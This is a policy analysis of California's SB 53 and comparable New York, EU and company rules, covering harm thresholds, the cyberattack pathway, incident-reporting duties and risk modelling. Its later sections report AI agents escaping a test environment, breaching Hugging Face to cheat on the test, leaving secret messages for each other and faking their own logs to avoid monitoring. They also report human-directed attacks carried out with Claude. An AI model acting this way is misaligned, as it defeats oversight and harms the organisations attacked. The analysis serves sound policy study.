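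Automation also weakens the assumption that fraud operations stay small. In December 2025 Indian police, working with the FBI, shut down a call-centre network that had defrauded more than 600 Americans of over $48.7 million. Such a network needs staff for every conversation, which limits how many victims it can handle. Replacing the staff with a model mainly raises the number of attempts, and perhaps the chance that each succeeds. It may not change the harm from each success, which is the only part of expected harm that counts under the single-incident rule.

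California's July wording was a reasonable answer to the problem of many causes, because it would have added up the losses from one scheme without attributing the whole country's fraud to a chatbot. It is harder to apply when separate schemes exploit the same flaw. Suppose 300 unconnected gangs discover the same way around a model's safeguards, and each lets the model run unsupervised until it has taken $4 million. The total is again $1.2 billion, and the developer could prevent further losses with one repair. But because there are 300 schemes, the July wording would count the losses together only if "course of conduct" meant the model's conduct and not the gangs'. SB 1047 would have come closer to covering them, because its crimes clause depended on what the model had done, not on whether the criminals knew each other.

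## What happens to attacks on hospitals, utilities and other infrastructure that stay local?

An attack on a hospital or waterworks usually meets the single-incident rule, which excludes most fraud, because one break-in causes all the damage. But it tends to cause too little harm to reach the cutoff, since these facilities serve only one district or town. Under SB 53, most such attacks also fail the pathway requirement, regardless of their size.

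### A town's water and a city's blood tests

In May 2000 bacteria contaminated the public water supply of Walkerton, an Ontario town of about 5,000 people, making about 2,300 people ill and killing seven. Nobody had attacked the system, but the outbreak gives a fair idea of what could happen if someone disabled water treatment in a small town. An economist's study for the public inquiry put the cost at C$64.5 million, then about US$43 million, or about 4% of SB 53's monetary cutoff.

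The casualty count comes much closer to California's cutoff. Sixty-five people went to hospital, and 27 developed a dangerous kidney condition. Counting only the deaths and the kidney cases gives a total of at most 34. If every hospital admission counts as a serious injury, the total could be up to 72. So an attack that made nearly half a town ill might or might not reach the cutoff, depending on the meaning of "serious injury", which the act does not define.

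Harm from an attack on a hospital is harder to count. In June 2024, criminals locked the computer systems of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and demanded a ransom. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Synnovis put its own costs at £32.7 million (about $41 million), which doesn't include what the hospitals spent on coping without its services.

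Most deaths of this kind are never identified individually, because seriously ill patients die in working hospitals too. Researchers have to estimate them by checking whether death rates rise during an attack. Using records from Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, Hannah Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That is a national total for several years, while California's act requires more than 50 casualties from one incident.

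Twenty-five attacks as costly as the one on Synnovis would together do a little over $1 billion of damage, but none would meet the cutoff for financial damage either.

### Five disruptions, measured against SB 53

Disruptions cause billions of dollars in damage mostly when many organisations depend on one supplier or one piece of software. The usual example is NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017 and that spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, a figure that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired*. American prosecutors later counted nearly $1 billion in losses for three victims together, while the drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. Estimates of even one company's loss therefore vary a good deal.

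In February 2024, criminals locked the systems of Change Healthcare, which processes bills and payments for much of American medicine. The company's owner, UnitedHealth, first expected the attack to cost up to $1.6 billion that year, but by January 2025 it put the cost at about $3.1 billion. Neither figure includes the losses of doctors and pharmacies that went unpaid for weeks.

The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 is better known, though its recorded costs are far smaller. Criminals got into the company's business computers, and Colonial shut its pipeline for about five days as a precaution. The pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million, and its chief executive expected repairs to cost tens of millions. There is no generally accepted estimate of what the fuel shortages cost everyone else.

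The last case was an accident. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count, including many in hospitals and airports. Parametrix, an insurance firm that specialises in computer outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of those losses.

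The table uses a hypothetical version of each event in which a frontier model materially contributed under human direction. In the CrowdStrike version, a model wrote the faulty update.

| Event | Deaths | Estimated loss, and whose estimate | Amount | Unit | Pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | None confirmed | More than $10 billion worldwide (White House) | Probably met | Met | Not met: people directed the attack |
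| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | None confirmed | $4.4 million ransom and tens of millions for repairs (Colonial); no accepted total | Not met on the recorded costs | Met | Not met: people directed the attack |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | None confirmed | About $3.1 billion for the owner alone (UnitedHealth) | Unclear: depends on whether response costs and lost business count | Met | Not met: people directed the attack |
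| Synnovis, 2024 | One, with the attack a contributing factor | £32.7 million for the company alone (Synnovis) | Not met | Met | Not met: people directed the attack |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | None confirmed | $5.4 billion for most of the Fortune 500 (Parametrix) | Unclear: much of the loss was lost business | Met | Not met: no attack, listed crime or escape from control |

None of the five events would count, because the pathway requirement excludes them all. Lowering the dollar threshold to $10 million would change several entries in the amount column, but all five events would still fall outside the definition.

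NotPetya is the hardest case to judge on pathway. Once its creators released it, it spread without further instructions and reached companies they may never have meant to hit. But SB 53 concerns the conduct of the model. If a model had only helped to write NotPetya, its involvement would have ended while people were still supervising it. If NotPetya had itself been a frontier model that chose its own way into each network, the attack would probably count.

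OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would exclude all five attacks because they did too little harm. Even NotPetya, often called the costliest cyberattack in history, did about a twentieth of the damage needed to meet the framework's cutoff on its lowest reading.

### How "assist" disappeared from the cyberattack pathway

California's earlier drafts covered some human-directed attacks. SB 1047 covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 at first went further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its July 2025 text listed four "dangerous capabilities", including the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The committee kept that wording when it amended the bill that month.

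By 5 September, legislators had removed the word "assist" and folded the list of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection includes the folding of the list among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". In July, cyberattacks had their own item with no condition about human involvement, and a separate item covered serious crimes that a model committed "with limited human intervention". The final text combines the two items and applies a stricter version of the condition to both cyberattacks and crimes.

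This may have been a deliberate concession, or it may have been a side effect of merging two items into one, since the committee's analysis doesn't mention cyberattacks when it describes the change. Either way, the result seems inconsistent with the weapons pathway, which still covers "expert-level assistance" to a human. Suppose someone follows a model's expert advice to put a nerve agent into a town's reservoir, and 60 people die. Those deaths count, but they wouldn't if the same person had used a model to break into the treatment plant's computers and the 60 people had died from untreated water.

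New York and Illinois copied California's pathways, so all three states have the gap. A drafter could easily have avoided it, as Michigan's HB 4668 does. According to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, that bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model".

### Is there another way to read it?

In Counsel Stack's copy of the codified definition, the model must act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must be "either a cyberattack" or one of the listed crimes. The oversight condition describes the conduct and comes before "either", so it applies to cyberattacks as much as to theft. A court could also note that legislators deleted "assist" here but kept "assistance" in the line above.

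Published commentary mostly repeats the condition without examining it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's note, quotes the phrase "meaningful human oversight". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* shortens the pathway to "autonomous cyberattack", and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* shortens it to "autonomous crime". These summaries all support the plain reading, but none discusses a human attacker with a capable AI assistant. The writers may have taken the exclusion for granted, or they may not have noticed it.

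Small wording changes in such summaries can greatly alter the scope. Lawfare describes cyberattacks "without sufficient human oversight", which would include an attack that someone supervised badly. The statute requires both a large enough harm and a listed pathway, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* joins the casualty and money thresholds and each pathway with "or". Read literally, that would make any unsupervised cyberattack catastrophic, even one that took down a single clinic.

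CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* comes closest to a contrary view. It describes the bill as requiring companies to test models for their ability to "enable things like cybersecurity crimes", which could include crimes that humans commit with a model's help. But this is a one-line description for general readers, and it offers no argument about the bill's text.

The committee's September analysis offers a better argument for the wider reading. It still warns that "malicious entities, including state-sponsored actors" can use AI to attack power grids, which plainly means people using models. The act's instruction to construe it liberally would also support that reading. But the warning is almost word for word the same as in the July analysis, when the bill did cover assistance. It seems more likely that staff kept an old paragraph than that they were explaining the new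 condition.

The word "meaningful" could be read to include attacks by unskilled people who leave nearly everything to the model. A teenager who types one sentence and watches an agent break into a hospital network, without understanding what it does, has arguably not supervised it in any meaningful way. This reading couldn't include attacks by an experienced gang that checks each step, which may well do more damage.

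There is a reasonable case for leaving assistance out. Security researchers ask models for much of the same help that attackers do, so a cautious developer might refuse both if the definition covered every kind of help with a cyberattack. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* warns of a chilling effect on this research because none of the ten bills has a safe harbour for it. But SB 53 already requires the model to contribute materially to an enormous harm, which would have excluded nearly all routine help even if "assist" had stayed.

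### OpenAI's wider category

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework closes the gap in California's second pathway, but only for OpenAI. Its cyber offense category includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and the description doesn't require the model to act on its own. Crimes that a model commits by itself, which California groups with cyberattacks, fall under a separate category, loss of control.

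SB 53's fines cover breaches of a company's own framework, so California may be able to penalise OpenAI for ignoring a commitment about human-directed attacks, even though the act's definition didn't require one. The protection isn't very firm, because OpenAI can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The wider category also does little to cover attacks on a single hospital. An attack like the one on Synnovis would fit OpenAI's description of who may direct a model, but it would cause far less harm than the framework's thresholds require, because they are close to California's.

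### What attackers have done with frontier models so far

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's reports on misuse of Claude. The August 2025 report described a group, apparently Chinese, that had used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government systems. It also described an extortion case with at least 17 victims, including healthcare providers and emergency services. If every victim had lost $500,000, near the top of the ransom demands, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of California's cutoff.

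In November 2025 Anthropic reported a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions and chemical manufacturers, and got into a small number of them. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported findings by the security company Gambit that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican public bodies. Monterrey's water utility was reportedly among them, although some of the agencies denied being breached.

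These accounts describe stolen data and attempted extortion. They don't report that anyone died or lost their water supply, and none gives a total for the damage. The absence of a figure is weak evidence that the harm was small, since Anthropic can see what attackers asked Claude to do but not what a hospital later spent on repairs. Spying is also hard to express as a loss of property, because the victim still has the original records. (Break-ins by developers' own agents during tests, such as the one at Hugging Face, are a separate matter, because no outsider directed them.)

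The November operation is a useful test of the pathway. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Measured by tasks, the attack was mostly autonomous, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps, which looks like meaningful supervision in any ordinary sense. If such an operation had destroyed $2 billion of equipment at a chemical plant, SB 53 would probably not have counted it.

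As models improve, attackers may stop making even those few decisions, and more attacks would then fit the pathway. The gap matters most for models that greatly speed up a competent team but can't yet carry out an attack without one.

### Why tests for large attacks may not protect small targets

Developers still test many of the abilities that a local attack requires. Finding a flaw in software, getting past a login and moving from one computer to the next are much the same tasks in a county hospital as in a national bank. To find out whether its model could help with a billion-dollar attack, a company has to measure these skills, and the results apply to smaller targets too. OpenAI's framework describes tests before release that serve as proxies for a model's risk. It treats a model's score as a minimum, since outside users may later get better performance from the model.

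Safeguards can protect small targets in the same way. If a model refuses to write an attack program, or the developer closes the account of a user who keeps requesting one, a village clinic benefits as much as a power grid. This is an advantage of deciding by capability, because a filter can detect attack code without information about how many people depend on the target.

OpenAI's second cyber tier refers to automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and the third to flaws in hardened critical systems. These are sensible thresholds for disasters on a national scale, because organisations whose failure would cost billions usually have professional defenders. They fit local attacks poorly, because many small utilities and hospitals have no such defenders. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 10,000 people, and few towns of that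 size employ a security specialist.

A model could therefore be quite dangerous to these places and still belong in the first tier, which allows for "material technical assistance" to attacks that use known methods. The framework doesn't list the safeguards for each tier, but it says OpenAI fits them to a model's capability and weighs the "scale and probability of harm" when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. By that test, a safeguard that would prevent 20 attacks on small hospitals counts for less than one that makes a single national emergency slightly less likely, and a company in a hurry could reasonably leave out the hospital safeguard.

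Suppose a developer tests a new model on two practice networks. One has the defences of a large bank, and the model fails to break in after 50 attempts. The other has old software and shared passwords, like many small hospitals, and the model takes it over in 40 of 50 attempts. A developer looking for a risk of $1 billion in damage could truthfully conclude that the model poses no catastrophic risk through cyberattacks, because it failed against the strong network and older tools could often break into the weak one too. A hospital manager would want to know about the 40 successes, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to publish them or act on them.

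## Do incident-reporting duties catch serious harm below the cutoff?

A developer that had no duty to assess a danger beforehand may still have to report it once someone gets hurt. Under California's SB 53, the reporting duty can start with one injury, far below the casualty limit in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But this lower limit applies only to deaths and bodily injuries caused in a few specific ways. A developer must tell the state if its frontier model escapes its control and breaks one engineer's wrist, but probably doesn't have to if the model instead destroys $900 million of a retailer's records and hurts nobody.

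### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of event, according to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The second is accessing, changing or copying a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run the model) without authorisation, if this results in death or bodily injury. The third is loss of control over a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the company's controls or monitoring.

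The act doesn't require that a bodily injury be serious, so a broken wrist clearly counts, and on the plain wording a bruise might too.

Deception is the only one of the four that can count before any harm has happened. It counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The severity cutoff therefore still matters, because the developer has to decide whether the deception makes a disaster above the cutoff materially more likely.

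None of the four kinds of reportable incident covers a customer who misuses a model and causes harm below the cutoff. Suppose the criminals who attacked Synnovis, the London blood-testing company, had used a frontier model, and one patient had died, as one did in the real attack. Nobody would have stolen the model's weights, the model would have done what its users wanted without deceiving its developer, and one death would not count as a catastrophe under the act. The developer would not have to report the death to California, even if it knew its model had been used.

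The same is true of most fraud. In the earlier example of an unsupervised model that takes $20,000 from each of 60,000 people, the operator wanted the model to steal, so she hasn't lost control of it in any ordinary sense, and stolen savings aren't a bodily injury. The developer would have to report the fraud only if the whole campaign counted as a single incident above the $1 billion cutoff, which is doubtful.

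### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Industry groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. The act partly addresses this by letting developers amend a report later, and the first version can be brief. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally, but developers don't have to estimate the damage.

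SB 53's 24-hour rule doesn't cover every imminent threat to life, because it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. If thieves copy a model's weights and announce that they will use the model to poison a reservoir tomorrow, the theft isn't a critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt yet, so the deadline doesn't apply. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, though the rule wouldn't require it to.

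Even the committee's own example is hard to fit into the definition. In its analysis, the committee describes a developer that must immediately notify law enforcement after detecting that its model helped develop a bioweapon. But until someone releases the weapon, there may be no harm from a catastrophic risk, no theft of weights, no loss of control and no deception of the developer. A court might stretch the wording to cover such an obvious emergency, though it is odd that the clearest case for a fast report would require this.

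Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. The duty covers only frontier models, so if a company's smaller model hurts someone, the act encourages a report but doesn't require one.

### What legislators removed in September 2025

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had much wider reporting triggers. According to a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have had to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if no one was hurt. Deception by a model was reportable even without evidence of increased catastrophic risk. Loss of control had to cause some harm, but "damage to rights in money or property" was enough.

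The amendments of 5 September removed all three. Access to the weights now had to be reported only if it resulted in death or bodily injury, and deception only if it showed increased catastrophic risk. Property damage from loss of control no longer triggered a report. The committee's staff listed the change among the concessions to opponents and described it as limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". That description is accurate for stolen weights but incomplete for loss of control, because destroying a company's records is also actual harm.

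Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called the final standard a high bar. They expected it to reduce companies' work but also leave governments with less information for preventing future harm.

Legislators had a reasonable case for narrowing the July wording, but they could have excluded trivial cases by requiring a serious breach, without requiring an injury. "Unauthorized access" to weights could include an engineer who opened a file without the right permission and closed it a minute later. A model might deceive its developer about something trivial, such as whether it had finished a tedious check. If companies reported every event like these, officials might overlook a serious one.

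Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, objects to requiring a report of stolen model weights only after someone is injured. She told the San Francisco Public Press that the theft itself should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it makes the entire model insecure and can lead to such injuries. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that a stolen model may still have some of its safeguards, but someone who fully controls it can train them away.

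A developer may also never find out that the theft of its model led to an injury. When customers use the model on the developer's servers, the developer can look through its records after an attack, but it has no such records when thieves run a copy on their own computers.

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March, and the developer notices within a week. In September the thieves use the model to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. Investigators trace the attack to the stolen model in December. Under the July draft, the developer would have had to report the theft within 15 days of noticing it, while there was still time to warn hospitals. Under the enacted text, the developer may have nothing to report until December, and if investigators never trace the attack to the model, it may never have to report the theft.

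Woodside nevertheless defended the final law as "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators decide what to regulate later, since nobody yet knows what harms AI will cause. This is a fair defence of SB 53 as a whole, because published frameworks and whistleblower protections also produce evidence. It is a weaker defence of the reporting triggers, because the September amendments let a company that has just discovered a theft withhold the kind of evidence Woodside wants legislators to see.

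### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, would have covered many of these warnings. A developer had to report an incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no harm had happened yet. The theft or escape of a model could count, as could a model acting without a user's request. This was a sensible middle position, because it would have covered thefts without requiring a report whenever an engineer opened the wrong file.

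The March 2026 amendment replaced this test with a list of incidents that follows California's, but kept New York's reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York will therefore receive reports of qualifying incidents up to 12 days sooner, but a theft of weights that has hurt nobody now qualifies in neither state.

### Four deadlines in Europe

The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident". It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several outcomes:

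- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission.

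The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns that phrase into deadlines. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, while Meta declined. The deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company has to report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model led to the harm. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment and for breaches of fundamental rights.

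The EU's rules cover harm to property and infrastructure, with no minimum financial loss or number of victims. They also require more information than California's. The first report must describe the harm and who suffered it, and the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

The two-day deadline applies only when the disruption is both serious and irreversible. Colonial Pipeline restarted after about five days, and the London hospitals eventually resumed blood testing, so neither disruption was irreversible in the ordinary sense. A developer whose model had helped with either attack would probably have had five days to report it, under the category for cyberattacks.

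It is less clear whether the reporting duty covers fraud. The act doesn't explain how large a loss must be to count as "serious harm to property", or whether that phrase covers stolen money. Losing $800,000 of retirement savings is serious for the victim, but a developer could argue that there was no "incident or malfunctioning" when a model wrote exactly the messages a criminal asked for. If the losses do count, the EU doesn't require them to come from a single incident, and the code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report, so 60,000 victims wouldn't require 60,000 reports.

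The table compares California's two versions with the EU's code for some typical cases. In each case, the total harm is below SB 53's severity cutoff.

| Event | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53, as enacted | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights; nobody is hurt | Report within 15 days | No report | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
| A model escapes control and destroys property; nobody is hurt | Report within 15 days | No report, unless deception also qualifies | Report within 15 days if the harm is serious |
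| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring; no harm follows | Report within 15 days | Report only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No specific deadline, unless it is also a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Criminals use a model to attack a hospital and a patient dies | No report | No report | Report within 5 days for the cyberattack or 10 for the death |

All these rules have a practical weakness because a developer can report only what it knows. A London hospital took a year to confirm publicly that the attack on Synnovis had contributed to a death. The EU's code suggests that companies look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, which should help them find deaths that make the news but won't help much with fraud whose victims are too ashamed to tell anyone.

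### Did the Hugging Face attack meet California's test?

The first real test of these rules came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents belonging to several developers broke into other organisations' systems. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, and that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

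Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the Mission Local article *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Snow was almost certainly right about three of the four triggers. The known harm is unauthorised access and stolen information. Nobody appears to have been injured, so the triggers for stolen weights and loss of control do not apply, even though this was plainly a loss of control. There is also no sign of losses close to $1 billion.

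The deception trigger is more difficult. METR, a non-profit research group, investigated and found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is a fairly clear case of deceiving a developer to avoid its monitoring.

The act's exclusion for evaluations doesn't fit this incident well. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, and the faked logs were unexpected. OpenAI could still argue that the incident isn't reportable because it happened during a test. Mission Local's description of reportable incidents as ones that happen outside of an evaluation would support that argument, but it omits the act's limit on which evaluations are excluded.

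The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents were seeking test answers, which is far less serious than a disaster costing $1 billion. But hundreds of agents had just carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, one of SB 53's pathways, against a real company while hiding some of their activity. That they could do this for just a test score suggests that the risk of a much worse attack was higher than people had thought.

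Snow may not have had this evidence, because METR published its findings in late August, more than two weeks after he testified. The office's later statement to Mission Local didn't address the logs. A spokesperson said only that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but this was not a routine cybersecurity incident.

The duty to report would have been clearer under the other laws. Under the July 2025 draft, the faked logs alone would probably have required a report. SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. In the EU, the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within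 five days. OpenAI could still dispute this, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't separately list cybersecurity breaches, and because the act's duties apply less clearly to a prototype that the company never meant to release.

### The other break-ins

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The harm was unauthorised access and perhaps some clean-up cost, with no known injury. The deception trigger also seems to fit this case less well than OpenAI's. If Anthropic set up the tests wrongly, its models may have attacked real systems without deceiving the company.

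AI agents entered Australia's Medicare portal in June. Such an intrusion can violate patients' privacy even if the agents don't alter any records. SB 53 would require a report only if the intrusion led to a bodily injury or met the test for deception, regardless of how many patients' records the agents could read. The EU's category for fundamental rights concerns obligations under EU law, so it probably wouldn't help Australian patients. Its category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the intrusion better.

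In early September, Reuters tied OpenAI to another case, this one inside the EU, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover this case or the break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta either.

There seems to be no public record of a report to California or the EU's AI Office about any of these break-ins. This is weak evidence that companies didn't report them, because neither authority normally publishes individual reports, and California's are exempt from the state's public records law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

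The public heard about these cases anyway, and for Hugging Face that is some reason to think reporting duties matter little. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day, well before California's 15-day deadline or the EU's five-day one would have expired.

But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet for long. The German incident stayed out of the news for more than three months. OpenAI has acknowledged it detected irregular activity in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. METR and its partner Redwood Research examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and at OpenAI's request they agreed not to study how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. If the law had required a report in May, officials could at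 least have asked what OpenAI planned to do about the irregular activity.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since opened an investigation into the attack. The investigation may uncover more than a short incident report would have, but it began only after the attack became public.

### What might change

OpenAI has called for California to amend SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Diario TI, the proposal includes monitoring for behaviour that could get past other companies' security and compromise confidential information. This would help a developer notice an attack like the one on Hugging Face sooner, but the developer wouldn't have to report it to the state unless legislators also changed the reporting triggers, which the proposal doesn't expressly ask for.

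Legislators appear willing to go further. At an oversight hearing on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November the state published recommendations for AI safety legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

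The next official evidence should come from the Office of Emergency Services, which must send the legislature and governor its first yearly summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. It doesn't seem to have published one early. The summary will cover only incidents that meet the definition, and will give only anonymous, combined information. The San Francisco Public Press counted just five companies large enough for the act's main duties, so the office may have to leave out much of the detail to avoid identifying anyone. If the office keeps its view of the Hugging Face attack and has received no other qualifying reports, it could accurately report no critical safety incidents for 2026.

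## Can an assessment before release tell whether a harm would cross the line?

An assessment before release can often show that a harm could be enormous, but it can't distinguish a disaster that would kill 40 people from one that would kill 60. Incident reports start with harm that someone can count. Before release, a developer can only test what its model can do, or how much the model helps people, and must estimate how that result would translate into deaths or dollars of damage.

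### The estimates between a test and a disaster

Suppose a new model solves 60% of a set of hacking problems, and the previous one solved 30%. To learn whether the new model makes a billion-dollar attack more likely, the developer has to estimate how much that ability helps a real attacker, who may already have good tools or may lack some other skill. It also needs the quantities in the earlier formula for expected harm: attempts, chance of success and harm per success. For a severity cutoff, the average harm isn't enough, because the developer needs the chance that a single success goes over the line:

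$$N_{>x} = A \times k \times P \times \Pr(h > x)$$

Here $N_{>x}$ is the expected number of incidents a year with harm above the cutoff $x$, $A$ is the number of attackers, $k$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $\Pr(h > x)$ is the chance that a successful attempt causes harm above $x$. The test score could affect all four factors, but it isn't in the formula, so someone has to judge by how much.

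In an invented example, 50 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and one success in 1,000 causes harm above the cutoff. That gives 0.05 incidents above the cutoff a year, or one every 20 years. If all four estimates were three times too low, the true rate would be about four a year, and if all four were three times too high, it would be about one every 1,600 years. Errors usually partly cancel, but if each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of three, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine.

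### Nine experts and a ransomware gang

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) quantified most of this chain in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They described nine kinds of attack, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a state's best hackers stealing missile designs, and estimated the expected yearly loss from each. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the researchers started with cyberattacks because AI is already increasing the risk there and the field is well suited to quantifying risk. Risk in other fields is therefore likely to be harder to quantify.

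For each kind of attack, the researchers first estimated the loss if attackers got no real help from AI. They split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assumed that the attack works only if every step does. They then asked how each number would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular hacking task, and repeated the question for harder tasks. A computer drew random values from the resulting ranges many times to produce a range for the total loss.

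Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine kinds of attack, in which gangs of about ten people extort money from firms with 75 to 250 employees. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. These specialists made their estimates separately, discussed them at a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

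The table gives some of the starting figures for the ransomware gangs, before any help from AI.

| Quantity | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code there | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of gaining an administrator's powers | 25% | 70% | 90% |

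The low figures for gangs and attempts give 75 attempts a year, and the high figures give 20,000. The chance of completing the three steps in the table ranges from about 1% to 73%. These ranges are wider than the real uncertainty because the true values are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. But they don't yet include uncertainty about AI.

The most likely number of gangs is the product of several rough estimates. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups that use ransomware supplied by others, and assumed that 200 of them were gangs of the right size. They assumed that 40% of those gangs attack small firms, that 40% of the gangs attacking small firms both lock and steal a victim's data, and that 29% of the gangs doing both get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten. They call the evidence for the second 40% "rather unclear", and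 if the true share were 80%, there would be twice as many gangs. Three methods of estimating attempts per year gave 150, 350 and 400, and the researchers chose 200.

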